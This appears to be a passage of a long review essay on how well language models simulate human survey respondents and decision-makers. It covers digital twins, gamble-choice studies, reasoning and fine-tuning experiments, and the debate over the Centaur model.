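The correlation measures how well twins rank people on a given question. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly. The full record improved this ranking, though a correlation of 0.197 is weak. The model with no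 personal information still had a correlation of 0.080, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model could respond to the wording.

Park and colleagues' 2024 correlations were much higher, but Peng and colleagues point out that they were calculated across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Some statements are accepted or rejected by nearly everyone, so a model can do well across questions without the information about individuals that it needs to do well across people.

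### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They had not preregistered these analyses, so the distortions are better read as hypotheses than as confirmed findings.

The twins differed too little from one another, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answer was also closer, on average, to the answer the model gave with no personal information than to the real person's answer. The average differences were 0.175 and 0.252, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

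Some loss of variation in the predictions is unavoidable. When a person's record contains little information about how they will answer, the best guess is close to the average answer. If predictions correlate 0.2 with people's answers, rescaling them to minimize squared error gives them a standard deviation one-fifth that of the answers.

A second distortion is stereotyping. The average twin with a full record was only 0.132 away from the twin built on demographics alone. In a study of fees and surcharges, liberals favored regulation more than conservatives did, and the twins exaggerated the liberals' support.

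The twins were also more accurate for some people than for others, a distortion the researchers call representation bias. They tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a marketer would learn less from the twin of a poorer customer than from the twin of a richer one.

Peng and colleagues call the fourth distortion ideological bias. Twins objected less than people did to employers using algorithms to screen job candidates, and in other studies the twins had a more positive view of human nature. The researchers suspect that the underlying model's training or its built-in instructions cause the bias, but they did not test either explanation.

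The last is hyper-rationality. Twins showed far more knowledge of marketplace fees than the people they were meant to represent. Each record included 85 questions on cognitive ability, and the prompt asked for human limitations, but the model still used knowledge the person was unlikely to have.

Twins did show irrational behavior when that behavior was well known. In one of the new studies, people were more likely to choose a green energy plan when it was the default, but a default made no clear difference to their choices about organ donation. The twins showed the reverse pattern, with a default effect for organ donation but not for green energy. Organ donation is the classic published example of a default effect, so the twins' answers about it probably came from that research rather than from anything in the person's record.

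### Other models and settings

Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to zero gave the best results overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Replacing the full record with a summary a tenth as long gave about the same results, although *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that the summary had done worse than the full record in Toubia and colleagues' original test.

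They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, without reasons, and again saw no significant gain. This was a limited test of fine-tuning. In each training example, the model received the questionnaire with every answer hidden and had to fill them all in. It could learn which answers tend to go together in one person, but it was not trained on the test task, which was to read a person's complete record and predict their answers to a different study. The fine-tuned model also became worse at following the required format.

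Other researchers had built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on people's choices in psychology experiments. As a twin, it was more accurate than the original Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Adding personal information improved its correlation with people's answers, but Peng and colleagues gave it only the short summaries because long prompts made it perform worse. Training on human choices in general evidently did not make it good at using one person's history. Peng and colleagues suggest that it may have struggled because it was trained to answer one question at a time and never on personal profiles.

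Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on groups rather than individuals. They combined 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinion surveys and more, and asked each model how a population's answers would divide. The score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people).

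The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Suppose 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would not. A uniform guess is 0.20 away. A model that predicts 60% is 0.10 away and scores 50, one that predicts 90% scores 0, and one that predicts 100% scores −50. (The published scores divide by the uniform guess's average distance over a whole dataset, which keeps evenly split questions from producing absurd values.)

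The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models scored higher, and Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds about the same number of points. The trend may flatten, though. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models rose from −12.0 at 3 billion parameters to 23.8 at 32 billion, but only to 27.6 at 72 billion.

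More reasoning before the answer did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower (39.5) with a reasoning budget than without one. Park and colleagues later tested simulations of individuals, using 64 of their participants, and found that the amount of reasoning made no difference to accuracy.

Ordinary assistant training, or instruction tuning, improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the tuned model being better at following the instruction to simulate a group but putting too much weight on a few answers. Large models benefited more overall, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scoring 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Part of that gain may come from the method, since the researchers read the untuned models' predictions from token probabilities and had the tuned ones write out percentages.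 The worse predictions on divisive questions are a problem for digital twins, because those are the questions on which knowing the individual matters.

### What defenders of prompting can reply

Perhaps no method could have predicted these answers well, and Peng and colleagues provide some evidence for this. For each outcome with enough data, they trained XGBoost, a standard prediction method based on decision trees, on some participants' records and their actual answers to that question. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 participants and the accuracy of one trained on about 75.

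That makes a correlation of 0.2 look better, but no more useful for predicting what a particular person will do. Inconsistent answers don't explain much of the shortfall either. If people's answers to the same questions on two occasions correlated at 0.64, predictions based on perfect knowledge of their stable views could still correlate at 0.8 with their answers.

Another reply is that richer data and newer models do better, as Park and colleagues argued in a November 2026 revision of their paper. They reran their agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and, in one condition, added each person's other survey answers to the interview. The results on the General Social Survey were as follows.

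| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The combined agents also reversed one of Peng and colleagues' main findings by agreeing more often with the real person (73% of the time) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64%). For agents built on demographics, the figures were 61% and 75%. On seven of eight measures of distortion, including lost variety, the combined prompt closed 46% to 64% of the gap between the demographic agents and people. It made no difference to hyper-rationality in the economic games, where no prompted agent clearly did better than predicting the average choice.

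The interview agents improved surprisingly little with the newer model, having already matched 68.85% of answers with GPT-4o. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the revision dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview script. Still, adding the survey answers produced the clearer gain.

An agent's accuracy probably depends a great deal on how closely the answers it is given relate to the question being predicted. In 2024, Park and colleagues hid every answer in the same category as the question, and agents built from survey data did clearly worse than interview agents. In the revision, they hid only the survey questions being asked, and the two kinds of agent tied. An agent predicting someone's view on one social issue could then see their views on related ones. Peng and colleagues' twins had much less closely related information, since they had to predict answers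 about hiring algorithms and luxury goods from personality tests and grocery prices. I expect a company asking about a new product to be closer to the situation in Peng and colleagues' study.

Four of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the answer. Three co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behavior, and the fourth holds equity in it. The researchers collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

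The table gives prompting only mixed support. The fine-tuned Qwen model outperformed Claude despite being far smaller than the leading commercial models. It also closed more of the distortion gap, a median of 69% against 53.5%. However, it had the advantage of training on answers to the same survey, and in the economic games it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Its training used people's answers without their reasons, so the result is evidence for fine-tuning on choices alone over prompting when such answers are available.

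### When only the average matters

Many users don't need to predict individuals. A company choosing between two advertisements wants to know which one people prefer on average, and errors about individuals may cancel out. Averaging the twins' answers worked in some of Peng and colleagues' studies. Twins' ratings of privacy violations had almost no correlation with those of the people they simulated, but as a group the twins ranked advertising practices in much the same order as people did. Their average judgments of how fair it is to target advertisements by demographic group were also close to people's.

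However, errors that all twins share do not cancel out. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer was 0.352 human standard deviations away from people's average. Peng and colleagues compare that to the error from surveying about ten people. In one study, reminding people to think about accuracy did not reliably make them less willing to share false headlines than true ones. The reminder did work on the twins, as earlier research would have predicted, so a researcher who screened ideas on twins would have picked one that failed with people.

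Park and colleagues' agents were better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Across five published experiments, the 2024 interview agents' effect sizes correlated 0.98 with those of the participants, but an effect of 0.33 standard deviations in people was 2.97 in the agents. Even in the revision, the combined agents overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from an effect overstated that much would recruit about 1/24 of the participants needed. The ranking may be good enough for deciding which study to run first, although five experiments are few to judge from. Agents given only demographics or a short self-description also ranked the effects well.

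Digital twins show a similar limit in opinion polling. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris, Leff and Enns wrote the study for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but the pattern is plausible because a model's training data contains far more about presidential approval than about questions that haven't been asked before. The larger errors matter because researchers would most want to simulate answers to new questions.

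Averages can also hide disagreement. Pew Research Center lists this among the common failings of AI estimates, along with stereotyping groups and representing Republicans less well than Democrats. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that using personal histories from a Dutch survey panel brought simulated answers closer to the human distributions, especially on stable traits and values. The simulations still failed to reproduce how people's answers to different questions relate to each other, so they would be a poor basis for dividing a market into types of customer.

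Researchers may not be able to tell in advance which simulated averages to trust. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of their experiments for both humans and twins. The human effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the predictions in all five, but the twins' effect did so in only two.

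## Choosing between gambles: prompted reasoning and reasoning learned from human choices

Peng and colleagues' twins were often more rational than the people they simulated, but most survey questions have no correct answer to measure this against. Choices between gambles are easier to judge, because anyone can calculate each option's average payoff.

Suppose someone can either take $50 or toss a coin for $110 or nothing. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the toss is worth 0.5 × $110 + 0.5 × $0 = $55. Many people would still take the $50, which may be sensible if they need the money. A model that always picks the higher expected value will mispredict them, as well as people who accept a lower expected value for a small chance of a large win.

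A reasoning trace lets a model work through this arithmetic, so asking for one could easily make a simulated person too rational. Training on human choices might correct that if the model learned to write about what influences people's choices.

### Reasoning step by step

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 problems from choices13k, a public dataset of choices between two gambles. For each problem, at least 15 people chose five times each, and the dataset records the share of choices that went to each option.

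The researchers asked some models to predict which gamble a person would choose, to predict what percentage of people would choose each gamble, and to choose as if they were a participant. Predicting and simulating differ in principle, because a perfectly rational model could predict irrational choices if it knew how people behave, but to simulate a person it would have to make those choices itself. One version of each prompt asked for only an answer, and the other asked the model to think step by step first.

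The table gives the correlations for predicting one person's choice. Liu and colleagues ran Claude 3 Opus only with reasoning, to save money.

| Model | With people's choices: no reasoning | With people's choices: reasoning | With expected value: no reasoning | With expected value: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
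| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, so its squared errors convert directly into rates. It predicted that the person would choose the lower-paying gamble in about 36% of problems without reasoning and about 3% with reasoning. Simulation gave nearly the same result. GPT-4o's reasoned choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's choices.

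The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because a percentage can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no rule. But if the percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the majority always chose the better-paying gamble, the correlation would still be 0.87, so most of the difference between 0.48 and 0.94 is real.

Reasoning did raise every model's correlation with people. It helped the models predict which gamble most people prefer, since people favor the better-paying gamble more often than not. But on a random sample of 1,000 problems, Liu and colleagues found that the reasoned answers to each problem were the same every time, even at a temperature of 0.7, so they collected only one per problem. If 60% of people prefer the coin toss and the model always predicts the toss, it correctly identifies the majority's choice but overestimates the majority's share by 40 points.

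That is why the average squared error of GPT-4 Turbo and both Llama models rose with reasoning, although their correlations improved. GPT-4o's error fell from 0.199 to 0.164, but it gave only one answer per problem in both conditions, so reasoning could not reduce the variation in its answers. Asking for percentages avoids some of the difficulty. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's error was 0.120 when it predicted percentages and 0.160 when it predicted single choices.

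The models also differed from people when they did not reason first. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to the predictions GPT-4 Turbo made without reasoning. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated probabilities correctly but ignored them in a minority of cases. People, by contrast, distort probabilities.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an appendix that varies the temperature, Liu and colleagues report a correlation with expected value of 0.54 for GPT-4o with reasoning at temperature zero. This is higher than the 0.31 they report there without reasoning, but they don't explain why it is so far below 0.94.

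The prompts may also have encouraged the models to calculate. They described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to compare expected values. They also specified a bonus of 10% of the winnings, with losses counted as zero. Someone who took that literally would ignore losses, so the gamble with the higher expected value would not always be better.

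The models could predict less rational choices when the prompt suggested them. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions came closer to people's choices.

### Learning to reason from people's choices

Zhu and colleagues used the same dataset to train a model to write its own reasoning. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and used 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. They kept all copies of a repeated problem in the same set. The model had to predict what percentage of people chose each gamble, whereas Liu and colleagues' main test used all-or-nothing answers.

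Zhu and colleagues compared three training methods, all of which adjusted the same small set of added weights, about 1% of the model's total. Two were forms of choice-only fine-tuning. The standard form trained the model to give a short formatted answer, such as 29% for option A and 71% for option B, and calculated the loss on both the formatting and the numbers. The other followed the method used to train Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and calculated the loss on the numbers only.

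The third was the reinforcement learning described earlier, in which the model made 12 attempts at each problem and received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the human percentage. A prediction with impossible percentages received no reward. The formatting bonus was 0.25 for giving exactly one properly formatted answer and another 0.25 for putting it after the reasoning.

The algorithm, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt according to the attempt's advantage, A. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, the token contributes

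min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

to the quantity that training tries to raise, where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. For a good attempt, there is nothing more to gain once a token has become 1.28 times as likely as before. For a bad one, there is nothing more to gain once it has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability. The limits keep a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the model too much, and a small penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original.

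Reinforcement learning has the advantage here, unrelated to reasoning, of giving more reward to closer predictions. If 71% of people chose an option, a prediction of 70% receives almost the full reward and a prediction of 79% receives less. The supervised loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the recorded digits, so assigning probability to 70 reduces the loss no more than assigning it to 79.

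The table below shows the results on the test problems. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, which is easier to read as the size of a typical error.

| Model and training | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained, with reasoning | 0.0694 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 7B, choices only, standard | 0.0144 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 7B, choices only, Centaur-style | 0.0155 | 12.4 |
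| Qwen 7B, reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 2B, choices only, standard | 0.0162 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2B, choices only, Centaur-style | 0.0163 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 2B, reinforcement learning | 0.0526 | 22.9 |

Learned reasoning did much better than the untrained model's reasoning, but it only matched fine-tuning on choices alone. The three trained versions of Qwen showed no statistically significant differences. With Gemma, a smaller Google model, reinforcement learning did much worse than either form of choice-only training.

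One method may not have had much room to outperform the others. The recorded percentages are imprecise because some come from as few as 15 people. When opinion is evenly split, a sample that small would typically be off by about 6 percentage points if all 75 answers were independent, and by 13 points if each person always repeated the same answer. The best specialized model of these choices, which earlier researchers built from the numerical payoffs and probabilities, had a mean squared error of 0.0113, or a typical error of 10.6 points. All three versions of Qwen were already close to that.

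Reinforcement learning also required far more computation. It used 12 long attempts per problem during training, and the finished model wrote 500 to 650 tokens before each prediction, while the choice-only models were limited to 30. However, it learned faster per training example, which could matter where human data are scarce. Other researchers have tried similar training on simulated shoppers.

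The Gemma result fits the formula for reason-first models, in which poor reasons lead to errors in the choices. Gemma's traces mostly failed to calculate and compare expected values. Choice-only training worked nearly as well on Gemma as on Qwen, so the smaller model could learn to predict people's choices even though it could not work them out by reasoning.

This experiment tests whether a model should reason at all when it could learn the choices directly. Judged on accuracy alone, it doesn't need to reason for these gambles. The experiment doesn't test rationale fine-tuning, because none of the models learned from reasons that a person or another model had written.

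### What the learned explanations are worth

Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that gives explanations as well as predictions, because psychologists can learn little from a percentage alone. They evaluated the explanations in several ways.

Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, compared traces from before and after reinforcement learning, with the final predictions removed. They judged the trained model's trace more reasonable 61.5% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from chance. GPT-4.1, told to act as an expert, rated traces from early in training slightly higher and those from near the end slightly lower.

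Approval of this kind is weak evidence that an explanation is true. People tend to assume that others are rational, so human judges may favor an explanation because it makes the choice sound rational. Psychologists have found this assumption of rationality by showing people someone's choices and asking what that person likes. Liu and colleagues repeated one such experiment, about choices between sets of candy, with GPT-4o, and its conclusions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

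Swapping the traces was a better test. When the untrained Qwen model was given the trained model's reasoning before predicting, its mean squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model was given the untrained model's reasoning, its error was 0.0695, almost the same as the untrained model's original error. The choice-only models could also write reasoning when asked, but it did not improve the untrained model's predictions.

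So the prediction clearly depends on the trace, but it may not depend on the reasons in the trace. Zhu and colleagues removed the formatted answer at the end, but the traces often include a step in which the model works toward a prediction, which could reveal the answer. The swap would be more convincing if they also removed every mention of how many people prefer each option.

They also trained the model on the choices of imaginary people to see whether its explanations would change. When these people always maximized expected value, the traces soon concentrated on calculating it. In another version, the imaginary people cared only about simplicity. If one gamble had a single outcome and the other had two, two-thirds of them chose the one with a single outcome, whatever the payoffs. The model learned to predict these choices, earning a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, and complexity rose from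 roughly 16th to 6th place among the explanations it gave.

Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that the reasoning adapts to the data, and to some extent it does. But about five other explanations still appeared more often than the only true one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model kept giving the old explanations because the prompt still described the task as explaining human choices. The model predicted people's choices almost perfectly, but most of the reasons it gave for them were wrong.

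How often an idea appears in the traces is weak evidence of how often people use it, because the untrained model already calculated expected values and the reward never checked whether an explanation was correct. Expected value and risk aversion were by far the most common ideas in the traces, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behavior. That suggestion is hard to accept on this evidence, though the traces are a good source of hypotheses.

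### Tasks without a simple formula

Gambles are easy to treat as calculations, so reasoning may not have the same effect on other choices. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) ran language models through nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how high to bid. It measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's, and tested step-by-step reasoning on Llama 3.3 70B by adding "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompt.

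Reasoning improved the match in five of the nine experiments. It changed the average answer much more than the spread of answers. In three of the four experiments where it did not help, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance before reasoning was added.

In one of the successes, the improvement is ambiguous. The model ran a shop for 25 days, buying widgets for $1 and selling them for $2, with each day's demand set by the sum of three dice. The best order is 10 or 11. People order more when they pay for the stock themselves than when customers finance it, apparently because they treat the two kinds of money differently. With reasoning, the model's average order rose from 9.20 to 9.96 when it paid and from 7.93 to 9.51 when customers did. Both averages moved closer to the best order, and the gap between them shrank from 1.27 to 0.45.

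Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning brought the average orders closer to both people's orders and the best order. But it also removed about two-thirds of the bias the experiment studied, shrinking the difference between the two conditions from 1.26 widgets to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues also had another model score the reasoning. When the reasoning gave uncertainty as a reason for repeating the same order, the match with people's orders tended to be worse. This is only a correlation, but it fits the identical answers that Liu and colleagues saw. People respond to the previous day's bad luck even when they shouldn't, so a model that keeps ordering the same sensible quantity will vary less than people do.

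However, the models were not always more rational than people. In one experiment, participants forecast the next day's demand and could revise their forecast after each error. In an unstable market, the best strategy was to adjust the next forecast by 94% of the last error. People adjusted by 89%, while the models for which Zhang and colleagues give figures adjusted by 26% to 71%. In a stable market, where it was best to ignore errors, people adjusted by 59% and these models by 15% to 40%. The models' smaller adjustments were closer than people's to the best strategy in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one.

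Everyday judgments of likelihood have no correct answer to calculate. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people questions such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual, given an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 statements from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each statement 30 times.

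The models came close to people on statements that nearly everyone found likely or unlikely. On the rest, they tended to avoid the middle of the scale, and their ratings almost never varied as much as people's. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 statements. On a sample of 30 statements, Kamath and colleagues found that more reasoning never significantly changed a model's median rating. Giving the models personas did little to increase the variation, and raising the temperature often made them produce streams of random tokens before their ratings varied as much as people's.

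Some of this is expected, since one person answering the same question 30 times would also vary less than 30 different people. Combining the answers of all eight models is a fairer comparison. The combined answers were closer to people's, but still not as close as those of a second group of people.

In 90 of the 100 traces that the researchers read, the reasoning covered other possible events before reaching a number. A model can evidently list the considerations that lead people to different answers and still give almost the same answer each time.

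*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that extended reasoning did not help models predict how people handle online security either, and that smaller models often did better than larger ones. DiSorbo and colleagues' step-by-step prompt had also barely narrowed the gap between models and people on exceptions to rules. Prompted reasoning seems to do less harm where there is no formula to apply than it does with gambles, but it rarely helps much.

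### Newer reasoning models

Models that reason without a special prompt also tend to follow expected value. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value, while ordinary conversational models stayed below 0.5. None closely matched people's choices, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

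Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles and chose ones on which people tend to depart from expected value, so the exact figures would probably differ on a broader set. Their comparisons of related open models are more informative. The versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently chose as if calculating expected value, while the conversational versions did not. This suggests that the behavior comes largely from training on problems with correct answers, which would make it hard to remove with a prompt.

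One change that did help was replacing the stated probabilities in the prompt with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which made every leading model choose more like people and less like a calculator. The effect was large for conversational models and mostly modest for reasoning models.

Asking a model to explain itself had less predictable effects. A one-sentence explanation made most conversational models more rational, but a mathematical explanation often left them less rational than the short one did. Small models may not benefit from reasoning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and reports that reasoning generally made their choices more consistent, but often made them more likely to favor an option because of its position in the prompt. Reasoning had mixed effects on their caution.

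Telling a reasoning model how to feel makes it less rational, but the effect is cruder than in people. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B followed expected value almost exactly when it reasoned, but never gambled when the prompt described even mild fear. Fear makes people more cautious, but they still take a gamble if the offer is good enough. The researchers got more human-like shifts by altering the model's internal activations directly, though these shifts were smaller and less reliable.

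The trend had gone further by November 2026. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, and estimated when each model would switch to the sure amount. The sure amount rose one token at a time, so a model that follows expected value switches at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The older models came closer to expected value when the prompt asked them to reason first. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the wording than the other newest models.

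Even the calculating models become more cautious as the stakes rise, as people do. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from being risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty, and the share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from 10% to 24%.

Most of these results concern what a model chooses for itself, and a model that chooses rationally might still predict that people choose differently. Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to testing this by asking nine models to choose on a person's behalf, estimating what that person would want. Five chose more cautiously for the person than for themselves. Kimi K3 switched at 7.76 tokens instead of 9.60, and Claude Opus 5 at 7.98 instead of 9.10. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.50 either way, as though the person would choose purely by arithmetic. The researchers didn't ask any people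 what they would have chosen, so it is unclear which models' estimates were right.

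## Psychology tasks and games: training on choices without reasons

Centaur is the strongest evidence that a model can learn human behavior from choices alone, although it did worse than GPT-4.1 as a digital twin. Its developers trained it on the choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, but not on their reasons. It predicted the choices of new participants better than the theories psychologists had built for those experiments, though researchers disagree about what it learned.

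### Ten million choices

Binz and Schulz (2024), in *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models*, had already fine-tuned language models on experimental data, and the resulting models outperformed traditional models of human choice. For Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, assembled a much larger dataset, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In some of the experiments, people played slot machines, remembered strings of letters or predicted the weather from tarot cards. The dataset also includes the choices13k gambles.

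The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text. One document contains the instructions and everything a single participant saw, chose and won or lost, in order. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and calculated the loss only on the tokens that record a choice. For the choice c_t that a participant made on turn t, the loss is

−log p(c_t | instructions, everything shown so far, c_1, …, c_(t−1)).

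The text that the model reads includes the participant's own earlier choices, which later became the center of the dispute.

Training kept Llama's original weights fixed and added small adapters to each layer. A layer that originally multiplied its input X by a weight matrix W now computes XW + αXL₁L₂, and training adjusts only L₁ and L₂. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, W has about 67 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have about 131,000. The adapters increased the model's total number of weights by 0.15%. One pass through the data took about five days on a single GPU, and longer training made the model overfit.

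### New participants, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. The equivalent probability is in brackets, and is roughly the chance a model typically gave to the person's actual choice.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive model |
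|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task, such as learning from rewards or choosing between gambles. Centaur did better than these models in all but one of the experiments that had such a formula. In the test with a new story, participants made the same kind of decision as in one of the training experiments, but in the story they traveled by magic carpet instead of spaceship.

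The comparison put the cognitive models at some disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a formula to each person separately, but here each formula had one set of parameters for everybody. For the task with three slot machines, the researchers took the parameters from a task with two, which may explain the very poor score of 0.98. *Not Even Wrong*, a 2025 paper, objects that the competitors included no models built on cognitive architectures, which are programs that try to simulate memory, attention and other mental functions together.

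The logic result is less impressive than the others. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, guessing at random would give a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama, but beating Llama is a low standard if Llama did worse than chance.

Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama on six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although the difference was not statistically significant on one that involved a long sequence of decisions. Three other fine-tuned versions of Llama, one for following instructions, one for reasoning, and one for a mix of skills such as role-play, predicted people's choices no better than the original. So the improvement came from training on human choices, not from fine-tuning in general.

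Researchers used Centaur to help work out a reason for people's choices that nobody had written down. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. One possible explanation, generated by DeepSeek-R1 from these choices, is that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. This explanation fitted the choices better than three older theories but much worse than Centaur.

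The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the new rule missed. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fit the choices about as well as Centaur did. AIC, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, fell from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

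Training on reasons as well as choices might still have helped. Psych-101 does not record participants' reasons, so Binz and colleagues could not train a second Centaur on choices with explanations and compare the two.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks?

Many people repeat their previous choices. If a participant stays with the same slot machine nine turns out of ten, a model that always predicts the previous choice will be right 90% of the time without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models when the text described no task, and that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

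Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In separate conditions, they deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions and with the order to answer J, and on two tasks with only the choices left. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues.

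However, the instruction to answer J is a weak test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text showed a participant who did not always answer J. A person who read that record would probably ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

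Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a reply, and they had not answered Live Science's questions when its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that tests on four tasks do not refute the broader program but do "shift the burden of proof".

Evidence in the original paper partly supports the critics. For the choices13k gambles and an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the participant's earlier ones. Centaur then did about as well as the cognitive models, so in those two experiments, at least, its advantage seems to have come from seeing the earlier choices.

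Using a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one is often reasonable, since someone who has turned down nine risky gambles will probably turn down the tenth. The critics make the stronger claim that Centaur uses these earlier choices instead of the task.

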